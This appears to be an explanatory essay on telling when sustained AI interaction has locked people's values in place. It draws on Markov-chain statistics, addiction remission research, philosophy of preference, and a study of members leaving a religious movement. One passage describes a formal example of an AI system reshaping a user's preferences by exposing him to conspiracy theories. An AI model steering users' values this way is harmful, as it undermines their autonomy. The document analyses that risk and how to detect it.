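# Detecting absorbing states in human value drift under sustained AI interaction

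## What an absorbing state is and why it is hard to observe

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Death is the usual example in models of illness. The idea also applies, less obviously, to what people want. A preference is what a person would choose or rank higher among given options. A value is a broad, lasting goal, such as independence or piety, that guides preferences across many situations. Both change over a lifetime. Value drift is gradual change in a person's values, whether or not the person notices or approves. If someone's values drifted to a set that they then never left, that set would be an absorbing state.

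The question matters in practice because many people now use AI systems daily and the systems adapt to each user. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that such systems help form what people want, from momentary urges to practical goals, identity and values. The hardest case to detect is a person who has changed so much that they no longer want to change back, because they neither complain nor try to quit. Such people are also hard to identify because no study lasts long enough to show that someone never leaves a state, and because people stay where they are for quite different reasons.

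### Markov chains and a three-state example

A Markov chain is a process that moves in steps among a fixed list of states, where the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* uses R. A. Howard's picture of a frog on lily pads, in which predicting the next jump requires knowing only which pad the frog is on now. The transition probability p_ij is the chance of going from state i to state j in one step, and p_ii is the chance of staying in state i.

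A state i is absorbing when p_ii, the probability of staying in it at the next step, equals 1. Statistics LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a man who walks left or right at random along a four-block street until he reaches his home at one end or a bar at the other, where he stays. If he starts at the middle corner, he takes four steps on average to reach either end.

A state is not absorbing if people have even a small chance of leaving it. If they leave so rarely that a study of ordinary length may include no exits, the state is near-absorbing. The exit rate is the chance per unit of time that someone in a state leaves it. It is zero for an absorbing state and small but positive for a near-absorbing one. When the exit rate is constant, the average stay is one divided by that rate, so a rate of 0.05 a month means an average stay of 20 months.

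An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a person who uses an AI assistant is either free, hooked or locked in any given month. A free person could easily stop using it. A hooked person uses it heavily but sometimes cuts back. A locked person no longer wants anything else.

| State this month | Free next month | Hooked next month | Locked next month |
|---|---|---|---|
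| Free | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hooked | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Locked | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the locked row and column leaves a matrix Q, with rows (0.90, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.75), that we can use to calculate how long absorption takes. The entries of Qᵏ are the probabilities that a person is free or hooked after k months, given their starting state. Adding these up over all months gives the expected number of months in each state. This sum, I + Q + Q² + …, equals (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here I − Q has rows (0.10, −0.10) and (−0.20, 0.25). Its determinant is 0.10 × 0.25 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.005, and its inverse has rows (50, 20) and (40, 20). Someone who starts free can therefore expect to spend 50 months free and 20 hooked, 70 in all, before becoming locked. Someone who starts hooked can expect to spend 40 months free and 20 hooked,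 60 in all.

Counting spells gives the same answer. A free spell lasts 10 months on average and a hooked spell lasts 4. One hooked spell in five ends in locking and the rest end in a return to freedom, so a person who starts free goes through an average of five spells of each kind, or 70 months in total. An observer would see an average of four recoveries before the person locks, and might well find them reassuring.

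Statistics LibreTexts also proves that a chain of this type is certain to be absorbed eventually, however small the monthly chance. This result depends on the assumption that the probabilities never change. Real probabilities shift with a person's circumstances and with the AI system's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to show or say, so a state may be absorbing under one policy and easy to leave under another.

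If locked people can instead return to the hooked state with probability 0.01 a month, nobody is trapped forever. In the long run, the flows between neighbouring states must balance, so 0.10 times the free share equals 0.20 times the hooked share, and 0.05 times the hooked share equals 0.01 times the locked share. The free share is then twice the hooked share and the locked share is five times the hooked share, which makes 25% free, 12.5% hooked and 62.5% locked. These shares stay constant even though every individual eventually moves between states. Population lock-in, where a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent across a whole society, therefore doesn't prove that any one person is stuck.

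The average stay in the locked state is now 100 months, or about eight years, and a two-year study can barely distinguish that from a permanent stay. A locked person has a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) of staying locked for two full years. If a study follows 100 free people for two years, about 27 will be locked at the end if no one can leave the locked state, and about 25 if people can. Even if people can leave, the study should expect fewer than three exits, and a few misclassified questionnaires could produce as many apparent exits when no one has left.

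### Seeing no exits

Drug-safety researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the investigators studied and for how long. A simple formula called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, uses the second answer to give the highest risk that is still plausible.

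If the true chance of an exit is p in each of n independent observations, the chance of seeing no exits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Seeing no exits in n person-months (a person-month is one person watched for one month) therefore puts the monthly exit rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For person-time data, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, which gives the same limit when there are zero events.

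Suppose researchers watch twenty heavy users for three months and none of them stops. That is 60 person-months, so the exit rate could be as high as 3/60, or 5% a month. The average stay would then be only 20 months, so the result is compatible with a state that most people leave within two years. Lowering that upper limit to 1% a month takes 300 person-months without an exit, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. Even at 0.1%, the average stay would be 83 years, which is permanent for practical purposes. No finite number of person-months can lower the limit to zero.

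One genuine exit proves that a state is not absorbing, at least for the person who left and under the conditions in which they left. Observing people who stay, however many there are, only lowers the upper bound on the probability of leaving and cannot prove that it is zero.

The rule also treats watching twenty people for three months as equal to watching one person for five years, which is valid only if the exit rate does not depend on how long someone has been in the state. Singer and Spilerman, in *Clustering on the Main Diagonal in Mobility Matrices*, describe theories in which it does. The sociologist McGinnis proposed an "axiom of cumulative inertia": the longer people have lived in a place or held a job, the less likely they are to leave it. Theories of child development suggest the reverse, that children become more likely to leave a stage the longer they have been in it. In one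 model of this second kind, the exit rate starts at zero and climbs. If the average stay is 20 months, there is a 47% chance that twenty people watched from their first day will all still be in the state after three months. With a constant exit rate and the same average stay, the chance is about 5%. Short studies of new users are therefore poor evidence about a habit that people might tire of after a year.

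### Stable people and sticky states

A second statistical problem arises when people do leave a state, but less often than expected. In 1955 Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy fitted a Markov chain to quarterly records of the industries in which Americans worked. *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys* (Singer and Spilerman, 1976) describes how they estimated the probabilities of moving in one quarter, multiplied the matrix of those probabilities by itself to forecast 4, 8 and 11 quarters ahead, and compared the forecasts with the records. In every industry, more of the people who started there were still there than the chain predicted, and the gap widened with time.

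They explained this by proposing that the workforce was a mix of stayers, who never moved, and movers, who followed an ordinary Markov chain. If a fraction s of the people in a state are stayers and M is the movers' transition matrix, the chance that a person who starts in that state is there after k steps is s + (1 − s) times the corresponding diagonal entry of M^k. This mover-stayer model fitted the records better, and according to *Statistical inference for a mixture of Markov jump processes* (2021) it was the first published mixture of Markov chains. Researchers have since applied it in medicine, labour economics and credit risk.

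A mixture like this can look very much like a trap. Suppose that half the heavy users of a chatbot are stayers and the other half are movers, who each have a 20% chance of quitting in any month, with no relapses. In the first month, 10% of the group quits. A researcher who took 10% as everyone's exit rate would expect 8% of the group to remain after two years, but just over half will. The exit rate among those who remain falls from 10% in the first month to 1.6% in the twelfth and about 0.1% in the twenty-fourth. It falls because the movers leave and the stayers make up more of the remaining group, while each individual's chance of leaving stays the same. A researcher who saw only the falling rate could mistake it for evidence that the chatbot's hold on its users was tightening.

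The two explanations call for different responses. If the state is sticky, it would hold almost anyone who entered, so keeping people out would protect them. If the people are stable, they might have stuck just as firmly with a newspaper or a bridge club, and the chatbot has done little to them. Records that begin after entry cannot distinguish between these explanations. Knowing how changeable the same people were before they started using the chatbot helps. Assigning access at random helps more, because it spreads stable and changeable people evenly between the groups.

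Mixed populations are only one possible cause of excess staying. Singer and Spilerman list four others: chances of moving that vary with time, lengths of stay that do not follow the constant-rate pattern, strong dependence on a person's past, and hidden variables. Survey error can also produce it. If some people give a wrong answer in the first survey, they appear to have moved when they have not, and the inflated rate of movement compounds through every later forecast. Widely spaced surveys can also overstate staying, because someone who leaves and comes back between two interviews counts as having stayed. In the leaky three-state example, a researcher who saw locked people only at the start and end of two years would find 83% of them locked both times, although only 79% had stayed locked throughout.

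The original mover-stayer model also fixes who is a stayer at the outset. That is a bad fit for value drift, where the fear is that a changeable person becomes unchangeable. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (Musta and Vittorietti, 2025) allows for that change. It models Italian students who might transfer between universities. Each student is still at risk of moving, is no longer at risk, or has moved, and the last two states are absorbing. If a student has not transferred by the end of the records, the records don't show whether the student was never at risk, is still at risk, or stopped being at risk at some point.

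Musta and Vittorietti can estimate the sizes of the three groups only by assuming a particular mathematical form for the transition probabilities. They show that without this assumption the data do not determine the sizes. Even with it, several answers may fit a moderate sample equally well. Detecting an absorbing state is difficult in the same way, because nothing recordable happens when a person becomes unable to leave. Evidence of that change has to come from something other than the record that the person stayed.

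### Four people who stay

One such source is the person's own attitude. Suppose four people have each talked to the same companion chatbot every evening for two years, for different reasons that a log of their use would not show. The first is content, having tried other ways to spend an evening and liked this one best. The second opens the app at nine o'clock out of habit. The third wants to stop and has tried, but cannot. The fourth used to want to stop and no longer does.

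In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as states of mind that cause choices. Some view of that sort is necessary before anyone can ask whether a person who always chooses the same thing is stuck. Under revealed preference theory, an old view in economics that they describe, preferring one thing to another means never choosing the other when both are available. By that standard, all four people prefer the chatbot, and there is no difference between them to find. Strohmaier and Messerli also distinguish changes that come from new information from changes in what a person fundamentally wants. Someone who gives up the chatbot's rival because the rival leaks private messages has learned something, and may want exactly what they wanted before.

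The third and fourth cases use terms from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting not to want the drug. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has both and acts on the first-order desire. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes, Frankfurt says this addict can meaningfully claim that the force moving them to take the drug is not their own. He contrasts the addict with the "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but does not care which prevails. The habitual user at least slightly resembles the wanton.

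Frankfurt's willing addict is the closest to the fourth person. Willing addicts want the drug and want to want it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that if the craving faded, they would do whatever was necessary to get it back. An effective treatment or a loss of supply may be enough to end an unwilling addict's habit, but a willing addict's second-order preference leads them to restore the habit whenever it weakens.

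| Person | Wants to continue? | Wants to have that want? | If stopping became easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Yes | Yes | Stays, unless something better appears |
| Habitual | Mildly, without much thought | Has not considered it | May drift away |
| Wants to leave and cannot | Torn | No | Leaves |
| No longer wants to leave | Yes | Yes | Stays |

Asking people about their second-order preferences would identify the person who wants to leave and cannot, and offering an easy way out would probably get the habitual user to leave too. Neither method separates the contented person from the one who no longer wants to leave, because both people say they are happy with their evenings and glad to feel that way.

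Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal example of this. An AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob never wants to see such material, and would want to be kept from it even if he came to believe it. Once exposed, he always wants to see it, and would want to even if he stopped believing it. Each version of Bob endorses his own preferences and condemns the other's, and no course of action by the system is best according to both. Carroll and colleagues add that the same mathematics, told with a different story, can make the influence look like a benefit. We judge that Bob was harmed because of what we know about conspiracy theories and how people are drawn into them, which the equations don't include.

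### Conversion, parenthood and the history of a preference

The main objection to searching for absorbing states is that many admirable changes have the same structure as Bob's. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also alters their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes Paul as saying that the second kind of change alters "what it is like for you to be you". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul's central case is becoming a parent, and other philosophers have argued that religious conversion also qualifies.

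New parents commonly reorganise their lives around the child and would be appalled at an offer to take the attachment away. Many would fight to get it back if they felt it fading, as the willing addict would. Parenthood has a low exit rate, wholehearted endorsement and a former self who might have been dismayed, yet hardly anyone concludes that parents need rescuing. A change is not suspect just because it is slow, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love as building up through steps that are not individually transformative, such as a coffee and then a dinner, until decades later the result is one the person could not have imagined.

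Paul's account also weakens the most natural remedy, letting the earlier self decide. If nobody can know beforehand what parenthood or faith is like, the earlier self's horror may come only from ignorance. Some philosophers reply that people can learn a good deal in advance from imagination or from similar experiences, such as caring for a much younger sibling. To the extent that they are right, the earlier self's objection deserves more weight, but it is still not decisive, because people are often wrong about what they will come to love.

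The usual answer to the objection is that it matters how a preference arose, as well as whether the person endorses it. Jon Elster developed this point in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when a person's wants shrink to fit what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished this from deliberate character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want less. As a safeguard, he proposed that if a person wants to do something and is equally free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives cannot have shaped that want.

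In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader, writing about deprivation, treated adaptive preferences as worrying only if they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and could be expected to change under better ones. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offered a test that does not depend on a theory of flourishing. A desire passes if the person would not have resisted the process that produced it, had they paid attention to that process at the time. Desires that come with becoming a parent normally pass this test, but the desire to use a chatbot every night might not if the person slid into it because the chatbot flattered them and friends stopped calling.

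Elster and Khader both connect adaptation with reversal, so that if the fox gets a ladder, the grapes become sweet again. Elster used reversibility to tell adaptation from learning, since what people learn from experience tends to survive a change in their options. By this standard, a preference that persists after the alternatives return looks more like learning than adaptation, but a truly absorbing preference would persist too. Restoring the alternatives can therefore show that a state was never absorbing, but if the person stays, the result is equally consistent with a considered judgment and an absorbing state.

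Christman's test has a different problem, which is that the process being judged has shaped the person judging it. Someone who no longer wants to leave a state will often approve of how they got there. Christman saw this and required that the judgment be free of influences that impair self-reflection, but it is still difficult to decide what counts as impairment. A more general objection to historical tests is that every preference has causes its owner did not choose, starting in childhood. The objection is fair and shows that the line between good and bad histories is hard to draw, but it does not show that being argued into a belief is the same as being deceived into it.

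Kanwal and Tran combined both considerations in one formal proposal for AI systems. Their reflective endorsement condition measures whether the person approves of the path they took, judging by the preferences they hold at the end. A person in an absorbing state who has no regrets gets a perfect score. A separate condition, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences relative to a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed otherwise. This condition can flag a person who has no complaint, but nobody can observe the baseline for that person, because it depends on how they would have turned out without the system. A comparison group can provide an average across many people, which is weaker evidence about any one of them.

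The history of a preference is easiest to record as it happens. Recording what a person wanted at the start, what alternatives they had, what the system told them and whether any of it was false would help distinguish a contented user from one who has stopped wanting to leave. An observer who asks about this two years later has to rely on the person's memory, and the person may have come to see those years differently.

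## Addiction: remission rates and the wish to stop

Addiction is the best-measured example of a state that experts once thought permanent. The director of Synanon, a residential community for people addicted to heroin, said that anyone with "this fatal disease" would have to live there for life. The psychologist Gene Heyman quotes this remark in *Quitting Drugs* (2013), then reviews four national surveys in which most people who had ever been addicted to an illegal drug no longer were.

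### Remission in the general population

*Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) estimates how many people who become dependent on these drugs ever recover, and how soon. It uses interviews with a representative sample of 43,093 US adults, conducted in 2001 and 2002 for the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC). Dependence was the diagnostic manual's term for addiction, and it required at least three of seven symptoms within a year, such as tolerance, withdrawal, or failing to stop after deciding to. Remission meant a year or more below that threshold.

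| Drug | People ever dependent | Estimated lifetime remission | Years until half had remitted | Yearly chance of remission in Heyman's curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 6,937 | 83.7% | 26 | 2% |
| Alcohol | 4,781 | 90.6% | 14 | 5% |
| Cannabis | 530 | 97.2% | 6 | 12% |
| Cocaine | 408 | 99.2% | 5 | 16% |

The last column comes from curves that Heyman fitted to the same data. The share of people who have remitted t years after becoming dependent is A(1 − e^(−rt)), where A is the share who will ever remit and r is the rate at which they do so. This formula holds r constant however long a person has been dependent, and the curves fit the data closely. Someone ten years into cocaine dependence was about as likely to remit in the next year as someone one year in, so there was little sign that remission became less likely the longer people stayed dependent.

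Smoking shows how a near-absorbing state could be mistaken for an absorbing one. About 84% of dependent smokers eventually remit, but if 2.4% remit each year, a study that follows twenty of them for two years has a 38% chance of recording no remissions.

Someone whose symptoms fell from three to two counted as remitted here, even if they still used the drug or were dependent on another one. Dawson, Grant and colleagues (2006), in *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence*, therefore sorted 4,422 people from the same survey into finer groups, which separated abstainers from people who had no symptoms but still drank at risky levels. A study of chatbot use would also have to decide whether remission requires abstinence, because a person might stop neglecting their friends for a chatbot and still talk to it every evening.

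The survey also depended on one interview per person, and it missed people who had died or were in prison. Heyman calculated that if the true number of people ever addicted to illegal drugs were 25% higher than the surveys found, and none of the missing people had quit, the overall remission rate would fall from about 80% to 64%. By the same calculation, it would fall to 20% only if the surveys had missed three people for every one they counted, and none of the missing people had quit.

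*Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports that in a later national survey in Canada, 72% of people with a history of cannabis dependence were in remission in the year before their interview. The American figure of 97% is higher partly because it estimates how many people will remit over a lifetime, while the Canadian figure counts those who have remitted so far.

Some people relapse after remission, but the best-known long follow-up found that most did not. Heyman reports remission rates of 95%, 88% and 96% after 1, 3 and 24 years for US soldiers who had been dependent on opiates in Vietnam. Researchers checked remission with urine or hair tests. However, these men had left the place where they took the drug, and people who stay in the same surroundings may find it harder to stop.

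### The clinician's illusion

Doctors thought addiction was permanent partly because most of the addicted people they met stayed addicted. In 1984 Patricia and Jacob Cohen named this kind of error the clinician's illusion. Clinicians overestimate how long a condition lasts because they see long-lasting cases most often.

Suppose that 100 people in a town become addicted every year, and that 90 of them recover after two years and 10 after thirty. On any given day the town has 180 short-term cases (90 × 2) and 300 long-term ones (10 × 30). Long-term cases therefore make up 62.5% of the people addicted on that day, although only 10% of the people who become addicted stay addicted for that long. The average addiction lasts 4.8 years, but for the people addicted on a given day, the average from start to recovery is 19.5 years. If long-term cases are also twice as likely to seek treatment, they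 make up 77% of the patients in a clinic.

Asking everyone in a survey whether they have ever been addicted largely avoids this error, because a two-year addiction and a thirty-year addiction each count once. Heyman (2013) reports in *Addiction and Choice* that until the mid-1970s almost all researchers instead studied people who had been in treatment, often in American prison hospitals. In some studies nearly all the patients were men with long arrest records and poor work histories, who were less likely than most to quit.

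The Vietnam veterans show how different treated and untreated people can be. About 6% of the men who were dependent on opiates when they left Vietnam went into treatment, and nearly 70% of those relapsed within a year. Fewer than 12% of the untreated men relapsed in that time. Treatment probably didn't cause most of this difference, since the men who found it hardest to stay off opiates had the most reason to seek help.

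Records can also make remission look more common than it is. In 1962 Charles Winick noticed that 73% of the heroin users on a federal register had disappeared from it by the age of 37, and concluded that they had quit. He wrongly assumed that the register included nearly every heroin user in the country. A chatbot company would make a similar mistake if it counted every closed account as an exit when some users had moved to a competitor. A therapist who judged chatbots by the patients who came for help would instead fall for the clinician's illusion.

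### Whether a minority is stuck

Some people stay addicted for decades. Heyman estimates that about 5% of people who become dependent on cocaine are still dependent well into their forties, and that more than 15% of those dependent on alcohol still drink heavily well into their sixties. They may be the slowest to recover in a population where everyone has the same chance of recovering, or they may be stayers, in the sense of the mover-stayer model, who were never going to recover.

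Heyman's fitted curves imply that some people never remit, although he argues for a single population because the yearly chance of remission among people who are still dependent hardly changes with time. The fitted share who eventually remit (A) is 0.98 for cocaine, 0.95 for alcohol and 0.94 for cannabis, so each curve is mathematically a mover-stayer model with 2% to 6% stayers. In the cannabis curve, the yearly chance of remission among those still dependent falls from about 12% at the start to 7% after twenty years.

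The yearly remission rate for cannabis falls by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Heyman treats this as close to flat, but it adds up to about four points over twenty years. Few people in the survey had been dependent on cannabis for that long without remitting, so the data are too noisy to show whether a small group was stuck.

Tobacco researchers have also looked for stayers by testing the hardening hypothesis. It holds that smokers who can quit easily do so first, so those who remain should be increasingly unwilling or unable to stop. Tobacco in Australia's *Quitting activity* describes a systematic review in which almost all indicators showed either no hardening or the reverse. Most of this research comes from rich countries with strong tobacco control, where higher taxes and smoking bans may have made even the most committed smokers more likely to quit.

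### Rational addiction

Two influential theories explain why people stay addicted, and they differ on whether an addicted person is acting against their own wishes. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) assume that addicted people have stable preferences and plan ahead. Past use builds up a stock S, which they call consumption capital. In the simplest version, the stock changes by c − δS per unit of time, where c is present use and δ is the rate at which the stock fades.

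With a harmful drug, a larger stock of past use makes the person worse off and a given dose less satisfying, but it also makes one more dose more valuable. A person who plans ahead weighs that value against the future harm of adding to the stock. Becker and Murphy define addiction as past use increasing present use, which happens when (σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss. Here σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, δ is how quickly the stock decays, α_cs is how much the stock raises the value of another dose, and −α_ss is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more easily addicted to harmful things.

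Use is steady when it replaces the part of the stock that fades, so that c = δS. An example with invented numbers shows how there can be several steady levels. Suppose the stock loses a fifth of its size each month, and a person's best plan is to use the following amounts.

| Stock | Monthly use the person chooses | Use that would keep the stock level | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
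| 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays at zero |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | Falls |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | Stays level if nothing disturbs it |
| 30 | 7 | 6 | Rises |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | Stays level and recovers from disturbances |
| 50 | 8.5 | 10 | Falls |

Abstinence and a stock of 40 are both stable. A stock of 20 is unstable, because a person slightly below it drifts towards abstinence and a person slightly above it drifts towards 40. Becker and Murphy use this pattern to explain why people tend to use cigarettes or cocaine either heavily or hardly at all.

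A temporary event can then have lasting effects. If we interpolate linearly between the rows, a person with a stock of 16 is moving towards abstinence. But two stressful months that each add 3 units of use push the stock above 21, and it keeps rising towards 40 after the stress has passed.

Heavy use in this model is persistent but not absorbing. A higher price or worrying health news lowers how much the person would choose to consume at every level of the stock, and can remove the upper steady level. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per head 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. They also predict that people end strong addictions abruptly, because present and future use depend on each other so closely that a slow reduction is not worthwhile.

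Critics of the model object that many addicted people are miserable and say they want to stop, which seems to conflict with the claim that they are following the best plan available to them. Becker and Murphy reply that a divorce or a death may have caused both the misery and the addiction, and that the person would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who want to quit but cannot with single people who want to marry but cannot. In their view, failed attempts are part of the search for a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term losses, and both groups will act once they find one.

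This reply explains failure better than it explains inner conflict. Some people join Alcoholics Anonymous or make other commitments to restrain their later behaviour, which Jon Elster and the economist Thomas Schelling explained as a struggle between different preferences within one person. Someone who expected to follow a consistent plan would have no reason to make such commitments. In *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, Smith and Tasnádi (2005) defend the economic approach on biological grounds by working out when it is optimal to form a habit. Their evidence supports the idea that past use makes present use more valuable, but it also points to a role for cues and self-control, which a simple planning model leaves out.

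### Incentive sensitisation

In 1993, the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a theory of addiction that makes inner conflict central. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. In vulnerable people, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more reactive, and the change can last for years after they stop using. Dopamine produces wanting but not liking, so reminders of the drug trigger stronger urges even though the person enjoys it no more than before.

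Experiments on rats first suggested that wanting and liking are separate. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate voluntarily, but they still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In a ten-year study of human drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported that they wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

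Heyman argues that researchers have not shown that such brain changes keep people addicted. Most addicted people quit. If years of drug use made quitting harder, the yearly chance of remission should fall with time. He also cites experiments in which rats that had taken large amounts of cocaine still preferred saccharin when offered both.

Robinson and Berridge reply that the theory is about a vulnerable minority, and that many people who quit by their thirties or forties may never have been strongly sensitised. They add that a person can resist an urge many times and still relapse by giving in once. They also cite newer studies in which stronger brain responses to drug cues predicted a greater risk of relapse. The reply is plausible, but the NESARC interviews did not measure sensitisation, so they cannot be used to test it. The reply would be circular if the only sign of vulnerability were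 a failure to quit.

If the theory is right, a growing gap between wanting and liking is a warning sign even when the person doesn't complain. Researchers have since asked chatbot users to rate the two separately. But ratings can miss some wanting. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both solutions were worthless and often insisted they had pressed the two buttons equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

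### Wanting to stop and managing to stop

Most smokers still want to quit. MDedge's *What predicts successful smoking cessation attempt* cites a 1994 survey in which 70% of UK smokers said they wanted to quit, and 1999 figures showing that 41% of smokers had tried to quit for at least a day in the previous year. Some may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, but a day without cigarettes is harder to explain that way. These smokers resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Heyman (2017) argues that people who reject their desire for a drug and then succeed in ending the craving meet Frankfurt's standard for free will.

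Studies of diagnosed addiction may exaggerate how common the wish to stop is. A diagnosis of dependence requires three of seven symptoms. One of the seven is failing to stop after vowing to, so people who have never tried to stop need three of the other six. A questionnaire for chatbot dependence with a similar item would be more likely to miss users who are happy to continue.

Wanting to stop is also a poor guide to who succeeds. *Are predictors of making a quit attempt the same as predictors of 3-month abstinence from smoking?* used data from 4,397 people in a UK trial, of whom 1,733 tried to quit within six months and 185 succeeded. Commitment to quitting multiplied the odds of trying by almost 12. *Predictors of attempts to stop smoking and their success in adult general population samples* (Vangeli and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies from several countries and found that motivation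 and past attempts strongly predicted new attempts, but only measures of nicotine dependence consistently predicted whether the attempts succeeded.

Smit and colleagues (2014), in *Predictors of successful and unsuccessful quit attempts among smokers motivated to quit*, likewise found that intention predicted attempts to quit but not success. The main predictor of success was self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can quit. Vangeli and colleagues' review found that age, sex, marital status and education did not consistently predict attempts or success.

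These results make sense if the exit rate is the chance of trying to stop multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the UK trial, 39% of smokers tried and 11% of those succeeded, so 4% stopped. A stronger wish to stop mainly raises the chance of trying. If the wish disappears, that chance falls towards zero, and the person continues even if they would have found it easy to stop. The same calculation applies to giving up a chatbot.

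Lopez-Quintero and colleagues found that men, Black people, people with personality disorders and people who had also had problems with other substances were slower to remit over a lifetime, in each case for at least two of the four drugs. In Heyman's analysis, half of white people with cocaine dependence had remitted after about three years, compared with eight years for Black people. These differences are a reason to doubt that the drug alone determines the remission rate. Addicted people who quit often say they did so for their families, for money or to avoid trouble with the law.

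### Insight and informants

Some people may not want to stop because they lack what clinicians call insight, the recognition that they have a problem. *Sex differences in cue-evoked drug-seeking tendencies among abstinent individuals with heroin use disorder* cites studies that found impaired insight in people addicted to alcohol, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, and others that linked impaired insight to less engagement with treatment and worse outcomes.

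Insight into addiction is usually partial. *Insight into cannabis use disorder in people with psychotic disorders* reports average scores of 5.6 for awareness of the harmful consequences of use but only 3.5 for awareness of needing treatment. A Canadian comparison group of people with harmful or dependent cannabis use scored 3.5 and 2.5. People who score low on the second measure may be right that they don't need treatment, because most people who recover from addiction do so without professional help. Insight is also different from wanting to stop, since someone may know what drinking is doing to their liver and prefer to carry on.

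Castine, Verdejo-Garcia and colleagues (2019) checked patients' accounts of themselves by giving matching questionnaires to 65 outpatients with cocaine use disorder and to people who knew them well. The questions covered apathy, disinhibition (such as impulsiveness and unstable moods) and problems with planning and self-control. The researchers treated the gap between the two sets of answers as a measure of poor self-awareness, and compared it with the patients' craving and motivation for treatment.

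Patients who were less aware of their disinhibition had more trouble maintaining motivation. The disinhibition gap was also associated with craving, but not after the researchers adjusted for social background and drug use. The gaps for apathy and planning predicted neither outcome. Three gaps and two outcomes make at least six tests. If six tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be about one in four. The study measured motivation instead of remission, so it is only indirect evidence about who leaves addiction.

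Disagreement with an informant does not always mean denial. *Neural correlates of impaired self-awareness of apathy, disinhibition and dysexecutive deficits in cocaine-dependent individuals* (Moreno-López et al., 2017) compared 65 cocaine-dependent people with their informants and found that some underestimated their own problems while others overestimated them. Other cocaine users judge themselves accurately, and Psychiatric News' *Abnormalities Found in Brain Area of Cocaine Addicts* describes a study in which brain deficits were prominent only in users with impaired self-awareness.

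Informants can report changes that the addicted person has not noticed, such as missed appointments or a shorter temper. They are less able to judge whether someone who is content to continue has made a considered choice. Informant reports also require a friend or relative who sees the person often, and a heavy user of a companion chatbot may no longer have one.

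## Religious movements: who left the Unification Church, and how

In the 1970s many parents feared that new religious movements had permanently trapped their adult children. Much of the evidence came from former members whose families had hired people to kidnap them and hold them until they renounced the faith. These people were not typical of members, just as patients in prison hospitals were not typical of people with addictions. In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) pointed out that scholars who believed in brainwashing had rarely studied current members directly.

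Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, spent years studying the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea. Its members, whom outsiders called Moonies, believed he was the Messiah. They gave up careers to sell flowers and hand out tracts, and agreed to marry people they had never met.

### Barker's workshop study

The church offered Barker access, but it took her about two years to get the terms she wanted. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could select interviewees at random. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and stays of days or weeks in the church's centres. The archive British Religion in Numbers (BRIN) lists her questionnaire samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.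 She published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

In her most useful sample, she followed more than a thousand people who had not yet joined the church. They attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, where church members tried to convert them. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

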